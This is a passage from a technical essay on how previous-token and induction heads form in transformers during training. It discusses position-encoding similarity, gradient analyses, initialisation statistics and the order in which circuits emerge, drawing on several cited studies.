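Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, proved a much more general result. In their task, each text has its own random rule for which letter tends to follow which, and the model has to work out the rule from the text. Each position's letter depends on the letter at one earlier position, called its parent, and the parents are the same in every text. If the parent is always the previous position, the task is a form of induction, and the first layer needs a previous-token head.

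In this analysis, the first layer starts with even attention and is trained while the second layer is held fixed. At each position, the gradient on the attention scores is largest at the parent. Its size at an earlier position is a version of the mutual information between the letter there and the current letter. Any earlier position other than the parent is related to the current letter only through the parent or through some other link in the layout, and information cannot increase along such links. The parent's lead grows with every step, until its attention weight is within order 1/T of 1. The second layer then learns to use the result, and the loss comes close to its minimum.

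For example, suppose the texts use only two letters. In half of the texts, each letter repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, and in the other half, each letter differs from the previous one with probability 0.9. The paper's formula gives a gain of 0.64 at offset 1 and 0.41 at offset 3, but zero at offsets 0 and 2. The letter two back does help predict the current one, since two repeats and two changes both lead back to the same letter. But the second layer uses whatever the first layer copies as if it were the preceding letter, so copying the letter two back helps in the repeating texts and misleads by the same amount in the changing ones.

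The push is multiplied by β0, the starting strength of the second layer. If β0 is zero, the first layer never begins to learn, which is the same cold start as before. For simplicity, the proof assumes that the layers are trained one after the other and that each position has at most one parent. When Nichani and colleagues trained full two-layer models in which every matrix could change, the first layer still converged to the layout. With two or three parents per position, each first-layer head learned a different parent, though they had no proof for that case.

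The most important assumption here is that every position has its own independent coordinate. W then has a separate entry for each pair of positions, so raising one score doesn't change the others. Like the lookup table, this encoding gives nearby positions no advantage. The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent can find the right position based on usefulness alone, as long as the encoding distinguishes between positions.

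Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied what several heads do when many positions matter. They trained a transformer with one layer and three heads on data in which the next token depends on the last 12 tokens, divided into three groups of four. The most recent group, which includes the current token, has the strongest influence, and the most distant group has the weakest.

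| Training step | Where the three heads attend |
|---|---|
| 0 | Evenly over all earlier tokens |
| 60 | All three mainly on the strongest group |
| 300 | Two on the strongest group, one on the second |
| 1,000 | One on each group |

The heads did not specialise from the beginning. When attention is even, the gradient formula gives every head the same gains, so they all move towards the group with the largest gain. Once the heads together predict what this first group can explain, the remaining errors no longer favour it, and the second group has the largest gain. One head then moves away from the first group, and the value matrices of the others adjust to cancel the errors it causes as it moves.

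Small random differences determine which head leaves. When Yüksel and colleagues gave all the heads identical starting attention weights, the model learned only the first pattern and stopped. The amount of data also matters, and with 600 training sequences the model learned the two strongest groups but gave the third very little attention. If language models behave the same way, many of their heads would first attend near the previous token and only some would later attend elsewhere, which would help explain the many partial previous-token heads in GPT-2 small.

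### When another offset carries more

Neither the gradient formula nor the sinusoidal encoding favours offset 1, and experiments support this. Nichani and colleagues recovered a wide variety of layouts, including some where the parent is not the previous position. Yüksel and colleagues reversed the order of importance, so that distant tokens mattered most, and still saw heads compete and then specialise. We should therefore expect heads to attend three tokens back in data where that token is the most informative. On this evidence, previous-token heads are common in language models because of the statistics of language.

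In natural text, gains fall off gradually over several offsets, and sinusoidal encodings blend them together. Position vectors one token apart are 97 per cent alike, so an update that raises the score at offset 1 raises the scores at neighbouring offsets almost as much. Suppose the gains are 4, 2 and 1 at offsets 1, 2 and 3, and W is a single free matrix that starts at zero. After one step on a long text, the scores at those offsets are in the ratio 1,754 to 1,758 to 1,681. The token two back scores slightly higher than the previous token, despite having half the gain, because the offsets on both sides of it also have gains. For the previous token to score highest, the gain at offset 1 must exceed the gain at offset 2 plus about 2.5 times the gain at offset 3, and gains further back raise this threshold further.

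English may not meet this condition. If correlations fall with distance as Cagnetta and colleagues measured, and gains are proportional to the square of the correlation, then the gains at offsets 1, 2 and 3 are roughly in the ratio 1 to 0.48 to 0.29, and 0.48 plus 2.5 times 0.29 is more than 1. A head with sinusoidal encodings might then spread its attention over the last few tokens at first and narrow it to the previous one later. For example, once the head divides its attention equally between offsets 1 and 2, o_t lies halfway between the two vectors, and only the better one still gains attention. This narrowing has to come from the fast pairs, since they differ most between neighbouring positions.

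## Whether similarity between neighbouring positions explains the heads

The claim that similarity between neighbouring positions makes the previous-token pattern easy to find could mean that an untrained head already favours nearby tokens, that similarity helps a head learn a positional pattern during training, or that similarity singles out the previous token. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

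### Where an untrained head attends

Training normally starts with query and key matrices whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero. A positional score is a sum of terms, each the product of one query matrix entry, one key matrix entry, and fixed numbers from p_t and p_s. The product of two independent random numbers with mean zero also has mean zero, so the expected score is zero at every offset, however similar the two position vectors are. *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization* (2023) gives the same argument for query-key dot products in general.

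Similar positions do get similar keys, because one key matrix produces all of them. Let every entry of both matrices have variance 1/512. Averaged over the random matrices, the product of the first number in the query at t and the first number in the query at t′ is K(t − t′)/512. The first numbers of the keys at s and s′ likewise give K(s − s′)/512, and products of numbers in different places average zero. A score adds up 64 query-key products and divides by 8. Multiplying two scores therefore leaves 64 terms that don't average zero, divided by 64:

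covariance of a(t,s) and a(t′,s′) = K(t − t′) K(s − s′) / 512²

For a single query, the covariance of the scores at positions s and s′ is proportional to K(s − s′). With the original encoding, each score has a standard deviation of 0.5. The scores of neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.97 and typically differ by about 0.12, while the scores of tokens ten apart have a correlation of 0.68. If an untrained head favours token 40, it also favours tokens 39 and 41, but it is no more likely to favour token 40 from position 41 than from position 300. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) also describes scores at initialisation as correlated Gaussian variables with mean zero.

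These chance preferences also depend more on fixed positions in the text than on offsets. The scores computed at positions t and t + 10 have a correlation of 0.68 for the same token s. For the same offset, the correlation is 0.68², or 0.46, because both the query and the key have moved by ten. An untrained attention pattern should therefore show faint vertical bands, where many positions attend to the same tokens, rather than a diagonal.

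*TENER* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2019), a paper on finding names in text, plotted the sinusoidal dot product against distance, then plotted it again with each of two random matrices W inserted. The original curve peaks at distance zero, while the other two have no clear pattern. The paper concluded that ordinary attention loses the encoding's sensitivity to distance. This is right for a random W, but training can restore that sensitivity by moving W towards the identity or the shift matrix.

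Treating an untrained causal head as attending evenly is usually reasonable. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the scores go to zero as the key dimension grows, which gives each of the t visible tokens a weight of 1/t. By the calculation above, the usual scaling keeps the spread of the scores the same at any key dimension, so the weights are only roughly even. In both cases, the previous token has no advantage.

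The argument fails if the query and key matrices start out related. If they are the same random matrix, for example, the expected positional score is K(t − s)/64, which is 4.00 for the current token, 3.89 for the previous one and 1.75 for a token a hundred places back. This head favours nearby tokens from the start, but it favours the current token most. Token embeddings of length 22.6, as in the earlier example, would add 8 to the current token's score, and the head would give that token most of its attention.

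Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, set up such a relation deliberately. They had noticed that in trained image transformers, the product of the query and key matrices often has a positive diagonal, so they started new models with a random matrix plus a multiple β of the identity. With d numbers per vector, the expected score is β times the position kernel, plus βd for the current token alone. In their main models d is 192, so this added term is twice the largest value of the kernel term, and the early attention maps somewhat resemble identity matrices. In language models, they found that the diagonal was often negative.

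Neighbouring positions can also become similar without sinusoids. In an untrained causal model without positional encoding, a head that attends evenly outputs the average of all the value vectors so far, and two successive averages share nearly all their terms. If the value vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the averages at positions t and t + 1 have a cosine similarity of √(t/(t + 1)), or 0.98 at position 20. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) measured this effect with an adjacency score. In a randomly initialised model, the score was 0.39 for the token embeddings and at least 0.84 after one or more attention layers. Similarity between neighbours is therefore common in transformers, and heads can use it from the second layer onwards, but it doesn't make an untrained head in those layers attend to neighbours either.

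### What similarity does to learning

A gradient step that rewards attending from position t to t − 1 adds a multiple of p_t p_(t−1)^T to W. For another query t′ and key s, the score changes in proportion to

K(t′ − t) K(s − (t − 1))

The table shows what an update from position 50 to position 49 does elsewhere.

| Query | Key | Change, relative to the intended one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 (previous) | 100% |
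| 50 | 50 (current) or 48 (two back) | 97% |
| 51 | 50 (previous) | 95% |
| 60 | 59 (previous) | 46% |
| 60 | 49 | 68% |
| 150 | 149 (previous) | 19% |

If the position vectors were all perpendicular to each other, every row except the first would be zero. Similarity therefore lets an update learned at one position help at the next, so this part of the second claim is correct. But similarity also raises the scores of the wrong tokens. At position 60, the update from position 50 raises the score of token 49 more than that of the previous token, 59. These errors largely cancel over many positions, as in the earlier sum.

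The 97 per cent figure gives reason to expect a sinusoidal head to attend to the previous token and its neighbours at first, and to narrow to the previous token later. A single update widens the gap in attention score between the previous token and a token a hundred places further back about twenty times as much as the gap between the previous token and its neighbours. If W is the shift matrix with a gain of only 0.02, the previous token gets about 18 times as much weight as a token a hundred places further back, but only 15 per cent more than the current token or the token two back.

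The prediction applies only to smooth encodings. For random, nearly perpendicular vectors, Bietti and colleagues calculated the first gradient step on the previous-token head, assuming that the later layer had already learned its part and that the vocabulary was large. That step raises the score at offset 1 and lowers the score at every other visible position by the same amount, so the head never favours a blurred window of nearby positions. Their head did learn early positions faster than late ones. They attribute this to the head only needing to mark the first appearance of each trigger token, which usually comes early in the sequence, so early positions receive most of the gradient. They do not attribute it to the head having to learn each position separately.

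Similarity isn't necessary, as Nichani and colleagues showed with their independent coordinates. In one of their experiments, the texts had 20 positions, and each even position depended on the one before it while odd positions depended on nothing. The position part of the first layer converged to exactly this pattern of dependencies. Sinusoids would probably make the pattern harder to learn, because most of what W learned at position 10 would carry over to position 11, where it is wrong. The head in the toy model of *Sparse attention 4* even relied on dissimilarity.

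The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to start training with attention biased towards nearby tokens. When Trockman and Kolter used their aligned initialisation for a language model with sinusoidal encodings, perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 28.87 to 28.21. (Perplexity is e to the power of the average loss, so lower is better.) But they also changed the value-output path, so the gain may not have come from where the heads attended. In an image model with an ordinary initialisation, they added a local preference with a trainable strength directly to the attention scores. Accuracy was 87.5 per cent with this preference and 88.1 per cent without it.

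None of these experiments tests whether a sinusoidal head starts blurred and sharpens later. Testing that would require saving a model at many points in training and recording the weights at offsets 0, 1 and 2. Finished models can show only whether some blur remains, and it does in the two-layer model with the look-back-two head. A pure two-step shift would give the tokens at offsets 1 and 3 equal weight, but from positions alone this head gives them 0.28 and 0.10. A smooth curve through the logarithms of its three largest weights peaks at about offset 1.8. One would expect this kind of pattern if gains at several offsets had contributed to one matrix, though other explanations are possible.

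Training may also leave a head blurred because attending to a window of positions is useful. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* tested the same model on random sequences of the form A X B … C X D … A X, where the last token alone doesn't determine whether B or D should follow. The model gave B an average probability of 0.065 and D 0.013. In longer versions, where the token that distinguishes the two cases was further back, the look-back-two head mattered more than any other first-layer head. Its wide window evidently gave the induction head information to match on that a sharp previous-token head could not supply.

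### Why nearness alone picks the wrong token

The third claim is false as stated, because the kernel peaks at the current token and is the same on both sides of it. Yan and colleagues explain that direction matters for recognising names, because a word before "Inc." is probably part of a company's name, while a word after "in" is more likely to be a place or a time. They replaced the encoding with one based on the signed offset, whose sine terms change sign between left and right.

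A head that favours nearby positions can come to favour the previous token in two ways. It can add the antisymmetric part of W, which shifts the preference back by one position. In a causal model, it can instead lower the current token's score, since the mask already excludes the tokens to the right. The table compares the positional scores, with the current token's score lowered by 30 in the middle column.

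| Offset | Nearness only | Nearness, current token lowered | Shift matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (next) | 249.1 | 249.1 | 231.7 |
| 0 (current) | 256.0 | 226.0 | 249.1 |
| 1 (previous) | 249.1 | 249.1 | 256.0 |
| 2 | 231.7 | 231.7 | 249.1 |
| 3 | 211.7 | 211.7 | 231.7 |

Lowering the current token's score works surprisingly well. With the next token masked, the previous token leads by 17.4, compared with 6.9 for the shift matrix. The kernel is nearly flat around distance zero and falls faster between distances 1 and 2, so a head that suppresses the peak at zero can use the steeper part and needs a smaller gain to attend sharply.

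Positions alone are unlikely to produce this pattern, as the earlier symmetric example showed, but token embeddings make it much easier. If W gives a token a negative score when it is matched with itself, it always suppresses attention to the current token and hardly affects attention to different tokens. The drawback is that it also suppresses attention to every other copy of the current token, including the previous token when the same word occurs twice in a row. GPT-2 appears to use this form of suppression. The negative diagonals that Trockman and Kolter saw in language models would also fit it, although they didn't connect them with previous-token heads. The method can't work in BERT or a translation encoder, where the next token would tie with the previous one.

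Running a head on position vectors alone can distinguish the two mechanisms. A head that relies on token content to suppress the current token should then score the current token highest. A head that uses a shift should still score the previous token highest, with the current token and the token two positions back tied for second.

*The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* reports this measurement for the two-layer, attention-only model. When scores are computed from positions alone, the previous token scores highest, the current token and the token two back come next with nearly equal scores, and all the others score much lower, which matches the order in the last column of the table. This head evidently uses a shift. Similarity explains why the two tokens next to the previous token also score higher than the rest, but not why the previous token scores highest.

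However, the model doesn't use sinusoids. According to *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, it learned its position vectors, which ended up arranged roughly in a helix. The dot product of two vectors falls as the distance between their positions grows and then oscillates, much like the sinusoidal kernel. The post suggests that the helix lets the query and key matrices shift by a few positions using a similar transformation at every position. So the measurement is good evidence that a trained head can use a shift, but only indirect evidence about sinusoids.

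The vector for position 0 is an exception, because its dot products with nearby positions are negative. The head fails to attend from position 1 to position 0 when it has only positional information. This failure suggests that the head relies on a shared rotation, since a head that had learned a separate rule for each position could have handled this one as easily as the rest. However, position 0 always held the special opening marker in training, and the head attends to that marker's content anyway.

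### Comparisons with unstructured position vectors

If similarity between neighbouring positions matters to training, a model whose position vectors lack it should learn more slowly or end up worse. Trockman and Kolter made the closest comparison in a transformer, training small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. "Aligned" in the table refers to their special initialization of the attention matrices.

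| Position vectors at the start | Query-key start | Value-output start | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal | Aligned | Aligned | 91.38% |
| Random | Aligned | Aligned | 88.70% |
| Sinusoidal | Aligned | Ordinary | 89.17% |
| Sinusoidal | Ordinary | Ordinary | 87.39% |

With aligned matrices, sinusoids raised accuracy by 2.7 points. With ordinary initialization they did little, since the plain baseline for the best model in the table scored 86.74. Trockman and Kolter conclude that the benefit comes from the interaction between the encoding and the aligned matrices. This agrees with the covariance argument, in which similar position vectors give a head no preference for neighbours until something relates its queries to its keys. But the task is image classification, where a patch has neighbours on every side and none of them corresponds to the previous token. Accuracy also doesn't show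 what any single head learned.

*Positional Encoding Helps Recurrent Neural Networks Handle a Large Vocabulary* (2024) compared sinusoidal, learned and fixed random position vectors in a recurrent network that had to output its input in reverse order. All three worked better than no encoding, and sinusoidal vectors worked best, especially when the input length varied between 32 and 64. The network has no attention heads, so the result suggests only that smooth position vectors can be easier to use in general.

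In *Beyond Sinusoids*, Zeris (2026) trained character-level language models on a small collection of Shakespeare's writing. The validation loss was 1.586 with fixed sinusoids and 1.474 with learned position vectors. This large gap contradicts the near-equality that Vaswani and colleagues found in translation, but it may have more to do with the size of the sinusoids relative to the token embeddings than with the sinusoids' shape. Learned vectors for neighbouring positions can also become similar during training, as in the two-layer model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity either.

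The experiments with unstructured vectors that do look inside the heads, those of Bietti and colleagues and of Nichani and colleagues, have no sinusoidal version to compare with. A decisive test would train the same causal transformer on the same text with several sets of fixed position vectors, all of equal length:

- The original sinusoids, which have both similar neighbours and a shift matrix.
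- The same sinusoids assigned to positions in a random order. The vectors overlap just as much, but each now overlaps with unrelated positions, so updates should interfere with one another.
- Sinusoids with the 256 frequencies π/512, 3π/512, 5π/512 and so on up to 511π/512. For these, K(d) is exactly zero at every distance from 1 to 511. One rotation still moves each position back by a step, but neighbouring vectors have nothing in common.
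- Random vectors, which have neither similar neighbours nor a common rotation.

The perpendicular sinusoids are the most informative, because the existence of a shift matrix and the similarity of neighbours usually come together, and here they don't. By the update formula, they should learn no faster than random vectors in texts of up to 512 tokens, since no lesson carries over between perpendicular positions. If they did learn faster, the fixed linear map that Vaswani and colleagues hoped for would be helping in some way that the formula leaves out. (Real models train the query and key matrices separately, and the formula treats their product as one free matrix, so this is possible.)

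Each version would need its own learning rate and several runs. With the shift matrix, perpendicular vectors give a margin of 256, while the original sinusoids give 6.9. The same weights therefore produce a much sharper head with perpendicular vectors, which a naive experimenter could mistake for faster learning. Experimenters would also have to record attention at each offset throughout training, because they couldn't tell from the final loss whether a head began as a blurred window. It would help to repeat the test on artificial text in which the token three back is the most informative. If similarity only lets what is learned at one position carry over to others, it should help or hinder a head at offset 3 about as much as one at offset 1.

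## When previous-token heads form during training

The order in which heads appear during training is evidence about why previous-token heads form. If they form because they help predict the next token directly, they should appear before induction heads, and also in models that never develop induction heads. If they form because induction needs them, their growth should depend on the later-layer head that reads their output. In small language models, researchers have seen previous-token heads form before induction heads. In artificial tasks, models learn the later-layer head's weights first and the previous-token head last.

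### The order in small language models

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) followed two-layer, attention-only transformers as they learned to predict text from the Pile, a large mixed collection. They divide training into five stages, which they take from an earlier study of the same models:

1. The model learns bigrams.
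2. It learns longer runs of tokens, with and without gaps (the paper calls both "multigrams").
3. It develops previous-token heads.
4. It develops induction heads.
5. It converges.

Their own contribution is a way to watch single heads change. The refined local learning coefficient measures how precisely the loss pins down one head's weights. Keep all the other weights fixed, and consider every setting of this head's weights, near the current one, that changes the loss by less than a small amount t. These settings fill some volume, and the coefficient λ is the number of times that volume halves when t is halved:

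λ = −log2(volume at t/2 ÷ volume at t), for very small t

Suppose the head has one weight, v, and the loss rises as the square of v's distance from its best value. The permitted range of v is proportional to the square root of t, so λ is 1/2. If the loss rises as the fourth power of that distance, λ is 1/4, and if v doesn't affect the loss, λ is 0. If the head has twenty independent weights and the loss rises as the square of each one's distance from its best value, λ is 10. A high λ therefore means that many of the head's weights have to be close to their best values.

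Nobody can compute this volume for a real transformer, so Wang and colleagues move the head's weights randomly near their current values and record how much the loss rises on average. They trust the resulting ranking of heads more than the estimated values, partly because the method assumes the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training.

The curves for different heads start out similar and then separate. Grouping the curves by shape alone recovers the types that Wang and colleagues had assigned based on the heads' behaviour, including previous-token heads and induction heads. In the second layer, heads with low coefficients tend to do something simple, such as induction, while those with high coefficients memorise many multigrams. We can use the coefficient to see when heads diverge, but not how the rest of the model uses them.

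The paper also reports that at step 8,500, the heads that end training as previous-token heads are helping to predict simple multigrams, and that they take on other roles later. This suggests that they were directly useful for prediction before the model used them for induction. But the paper finds that the two-layer model stops behaving like a one-layer model around the third stage. A one-layer model can use a previous-token head for direct prediction just as well, so something in the second layer had probably begun to use the first layer's output by then.

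A previous-token head may become useful to later layers before any induction head exists. Wang and colleagues also found first-layer heads that stop predicting some simple multigrams and start passing information to second-layer heads, which then handle harder patterns such as nested brackets.

### Tasks that reverse the order

In the artificial task of Bietti and colleagues, each sequence of 256 characters follows the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare, except that a few trigger characters are always followed by a particular character, chosen anew for every sequence. The next character therefore depends on the current one and on the sequence's own rule. The character before the current one adds almost nothing to the prediction, unless it helps the model find an earlier occurrence of the trigger.

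Their freezing experiments, described earlier, counted the loss only where a trigger recurred, removed the feed-forward layer, and left the first layer's value-output path at its random starting values. This made the first head's output nearly perpendicular to every vector that the output layer responds to, so the head could help only through the second layer. Under these conditions, the previous-token head was the last part to become learnable, although training both layers' matches together seemed to work even better.

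Their gradient analysis assumes that the previous-token match is learned last. The theorem shows that a gradient step on the output matrix, followed by one on the second layer's match and then one on the first layer's previous-token match, produces an induction circuit. It doesn't prove that the matrices would be learned in the same order if they were all trained together.

Muşat and colleagues do prove an order for joint training, though in a much simpler model. It is the item–label task from earlier, with N pairs in the list and only the circuit's three numbers free to change. One fixed matrix turns each item's position vector into its label's, so a single number controls attention to the preceding item at every position, much as a single shift matrix can with sinusoids. All three numbers start at zero, and they reach one half in this order:

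| What the number controls | Time to reach one half |
|---|---|
| Output of the attended label | Proportional to N |
| Match between the query and the right label | Proportional to N² |
| Attention from each label to its item | Proportional to N², and last |

With even attention, the correct label makes up only about 1/N of what the second layer copies, so the output weight receives a gradient of about that size. The faint trace of the item that the match relies on is also about 1/N as strong as a full copy, which reduces the match's gradient to about 1/N². Attention to the preceding item has to wait for both. Doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the total time. (The proof assumes that the query always concerns the last pair, and that all the vectors involved are perpendicular.)

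In both tasks, the previous-token head is useful only as part of the circuit, and it forms last. Neither task rewards direct prediction from the previous token, so they don't show whether it would have produced the head sooner.

### Why both orders are possible

The studies conflict partly because they measure different things. Bietti et al. and Muşat et al. inspect the weights, while researchers usually identify an induction head by where it attends. The head can't attend to the right place until an earlier head supplies the previous token.

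A test based on attention can make an induction head seem to form after the previous-token head, even if the induction head's matching weights were finished first. Suppose those weights would give a full copy of the right predecessor a score of 6. If the first layer still attends evenly, the vector at position 64 holds only 1/64 of a copy. The score is then 0.09, which gives that position at most 10 per cent more attention than a token with no match, so the test would not detect an induction head. As soon as the first layer attends to the previous token, the score rises to 6 and the test would detect one.

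This makes the order alone weak evidence in language models. A separate previous-token stage is more informative. If the previous-token head were the last part of the circuit to form, induction would appear at almost the same time. In the models of Wang and colleagues, previous-token heads develop while induction heads are still missing, so a signal other than induction must have started them, either direct prediction or some other use in the second layer.

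A small calculation shows how one process can give both orders. Let h be how far the previous-token head has formed and m how far the later head's match has formed. Both start at zero and grow at these rates:

rate of h = u + m

rate of m = h + 0.1

Here u is the direct value of the previous token. The match m adds to the growth of h because it gives the head a second use, and the 0.1 represents the weak signal that evenly spread attention provides. The last column below splits the growth of h until it reaches one half into the parts that came from u and from m.

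| Direct value u | Time when h reaches 0.5 | Time when m reaches 0.5 | Share of h due to the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.48 | 2.31 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 2.07 | 2.00 | 79% |
| 0.15 | 1.58 | 1.64 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.14 | 17% |

With little or no direct value, the match comes first, as in the artificial tasks. Once the direct value exceeds the trace, the previous-token head comes first, as in text. At u = 0.15 the head comes first even though the circuit supplied more than half of its growth, because the order depends on which signal is stronger at the start of training and most of the circuit's contribution comes later. Real training is more complicated, but adding detail would hardly make the order a better guide to what caused the head to grow.

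### Supplying the head from the start

Intervening during training gives better evidence than observing the order in which heads form. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) fixed parts of the induction circuit at their ideal values from the first training step, which they call clamping, and trained the rest.

Their two-layer models saw two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image of the same character as one of the two. The model had to give the matching label. Labels were random in every sequence, so only the context could supply the answer. An ordinary model first reached a plateau at 50 per cent accuracy, where it was choosing between the two labels it had seen, and then improved to 99.99 per cent. The clamping runs used a single second-layer head:

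| Parts supplied from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| Attention to the previous token, and copying it | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 75,000 steps |
| The later head's copying of the label | Small plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 steps |
| Everything needed to match the query with the right label | Smooth fall with no plateau |

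A perfect previous-token pattern barely helped on its own. Also supplying the copied content, in a form that the later head could easily separate from the rest of the stream, made the fall much shorter. So in this task, learning to attend to the previous token was not what delayed the circuit. Singh and colleagues conclude that the previous-token head, the later head's matching, and the later head's copying have to develop together. The model learns each one fairly smoothly when the other two are supplied.

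The sequences had only five tokens, which is probably why the attention pattern mattered so little. An untrained head that attends evenly already gives the previous token half its attention at the first label and a quarter at the second. In the model of Muşat and colleagues, the corresponding trace shrinks as 1/N, so a ready-made previous-token head should speed up the match far more when the list is long. In language models with much longer contexts, smeared keys, which supply the previous token's key, did make induction appear earlier.

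Even in this task, the first-layer heads contribute directly to the output during part of training. When Singh and colleagues cut the path from those heads to the output in the finished model, accuracy fell by only 0.01 points. But the same cut at earlier checkpoints showed that the heads had been reducing the loss directly, perhaps by learning which tokens tend to go together. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in text, though Singh and colleagues' result covers the whole first layer, not just the previous-token heads.

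The first layer ended up with three previous-token heads. Any one of them could raise at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance, so the number of previous-token heads in a model doesn't measure how many its circuits need.

### Whether longer contexts delay the circuit

Muşat and colleagues predict that longer contexts slow the circuit down, and Zucchet and colleagues found the same for a related recall task. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) report the opposite for natural text. They trained GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of web text, with different batch sizes B (the number of texts per update) and context sizes C, and fitted this formula for the number of updates at which induction heads appear:

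updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Model size made no significant difference, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. For batches of 16 texts, the formula gives:

| Context size | Updates | Tokens seen |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 6,600 | 27 million |
| 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 2,048 | 1,800 | 60 million |

With longer contexts, induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens, so part of the disagreement comes from measuring training in different units. Larger batches also reduce the number of updates but raise the number of tokens. The formula therefore makes it less surprising that Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form only between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts, while much smaller runs form them within tens of millions.

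Aoyama and colleagues attribute the rest to the task. In natural text, a longer context gives each update more tokens to learn from and contains more repeated bigrams, but it also puts more distractors between a token and its earlier copy. In Muşat and colleagues' proof, a longer context has neither advantage, because the proof uses the exact average gradient, which extra data can't make more accurate, and every list contains exactly one match regardless of length. A longer list therefore only adds distractors. This explanation seems broadly right to me for these two studies, but nobody has yet varied the three effects separately in one model.

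Repetition decides whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues generated text from natural bigram statistics and controlled two quantities: the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A from a pair A B, and the probability that B then follows again. Across 60 models, the dividing line was roughly

required reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

B has to follow about 37 per cent of the time if 10 per cent of tokens are such repeats, and about 89 per cent of the time if 1 per cent are. The reliability of the repeats matters more than their frequency. This fits the gradient argument, in which attending to an earlier copy helps a later head only if the token after that copy is, on average, a good guess for the next token.

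### Checkpoints of GPT-2 and larger models

In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) tracked how attention scores vary with distance during the training of GPT-2, a full-sized architecture. They gave the model 500 common tokens in random order, followed by the same 500 again, and measured how strongly each token in the second half attended to each token in the first. They counted a head as an induction head if, within ten tokens of the current token's earlier copy, its score was highest for the token just after that copy. The recency slope is the average rate at which these heads' scores increase as tokens become more recent.

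| Training step | Heads counted | Recency slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 100 | 4 | 0 |
| 500 | 3 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 0.0015 |
| 2,000 | 16 | 0.0018 |
| 3,000 | 19 | 0.0032 |
| 4,000 | 20 | 0.0029 |

The four heads at step 0 are due to chance. If each of the model's 144 heads peaked at random on one of the 21 possible places, about 7 would peak at the right one. Real induction heads and a preference for recent tokens both appear between steps 500 and 1,000, and these checkpoints are too far apart to separate the two. The model's position vectors are learned and start out random. Mistry and colleagues found that the vectors of nearby positions became more correlated as training went on, so in this model the similarity between neighbours developed during training.

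However, the slope is poor evidence about previous-token heads. It excludes everything within 50 tokens of the earlier copy, covers only the heads counted as induction heads, and measures only attention from the second half of the text to the first. It shows a broad drift towards recent tokens, which a head could have without favouring the previous token in particular. These runs used Wikipedia articles. On a much larger sample of web text, the average induction score rose a hundredfold between steps 500 and 1,000, so how sudden the change looks also depends on the data.

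Studies of larger models mostly measure when induction heads form. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) plots induction scores across training checkpoints for two models with about 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examines whether the timing of induction and first-token attention carries over between three architectures of about a billion parameters.

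Public checkpoints are often too sparse to show when attention heads form. Aoyama and colleagues note that the earliest OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens. Their formula predicts that induction appears after about 820 million tokens, or 390 updates, with batches of 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens each. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) avoided this problem by retraining Pythia-14M, a very small model, and saving it every 100 steps for the first 20,000. The scores of the heads that became induction heads rose while the other heads stayed inactive.

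Experimenters could use the same checkpoints to find when previous-token heads form. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) says that an induction head begins to form when its score leaves the early noise level of about 0.1. For a previous-token head, the natural score is the average weight at offset 1, but its starting level depends on the length of the text. As calculated earlier, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens of a 50-token prompt scores about 0.09. Experimenters would therefore need long texts, or a comparison with offset 2, to avoid dating the head too early.

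### Language models without induction heads

If direct prediction explains why previous-token heads form, they should form in ordinary text even when induction heads don't. Timing alone can't test this, but the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained could provide a test. Induction heads failed to form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, and also when only 30 per cent of the training passages contained a repeated bigram. Those passages were still natural text, in which the token before "to" helps to predict the one after it. The main results cover only induction heads, so the previous-token heads in these models still need to be counted. The runs with few repeats are better suited to this than the runs with short contexts, where even an untrained head gives the previous token a large weight.

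*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports a similar test, comparing ordinary training with HAPAX, a scheme designed to remove the reward for copying from the context. Heads that match a token with its earlier copy still appeared under HAPAX, but they were fewer and weaker, and developed gradually over 1,800 steps instead of suddenly. Six of the ten strongest lowered the probability of the token they would normally copy, compared with two of the ten strongest under ordinary training.

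If previous-token heads under HAPAX were as sharp as usual and formed at the usual time, the reward for induction could hardly be their main cause. Weaker or later heads would be harder to interpret. HAPAX stops rewarding the model for predicting tokens it can copy from the context, but many of these are also easy to predict from the two tokens before them, as "City" is after "New York". Removing their reward therefore weakens the direct incentive to use the previous token as well as the incentive from induction. Experimenters would have to check that the previous token helps predict the remaining tokens as much as it does in ordinary text.

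## Previous-token heads with learned, rotary and no positional encodings

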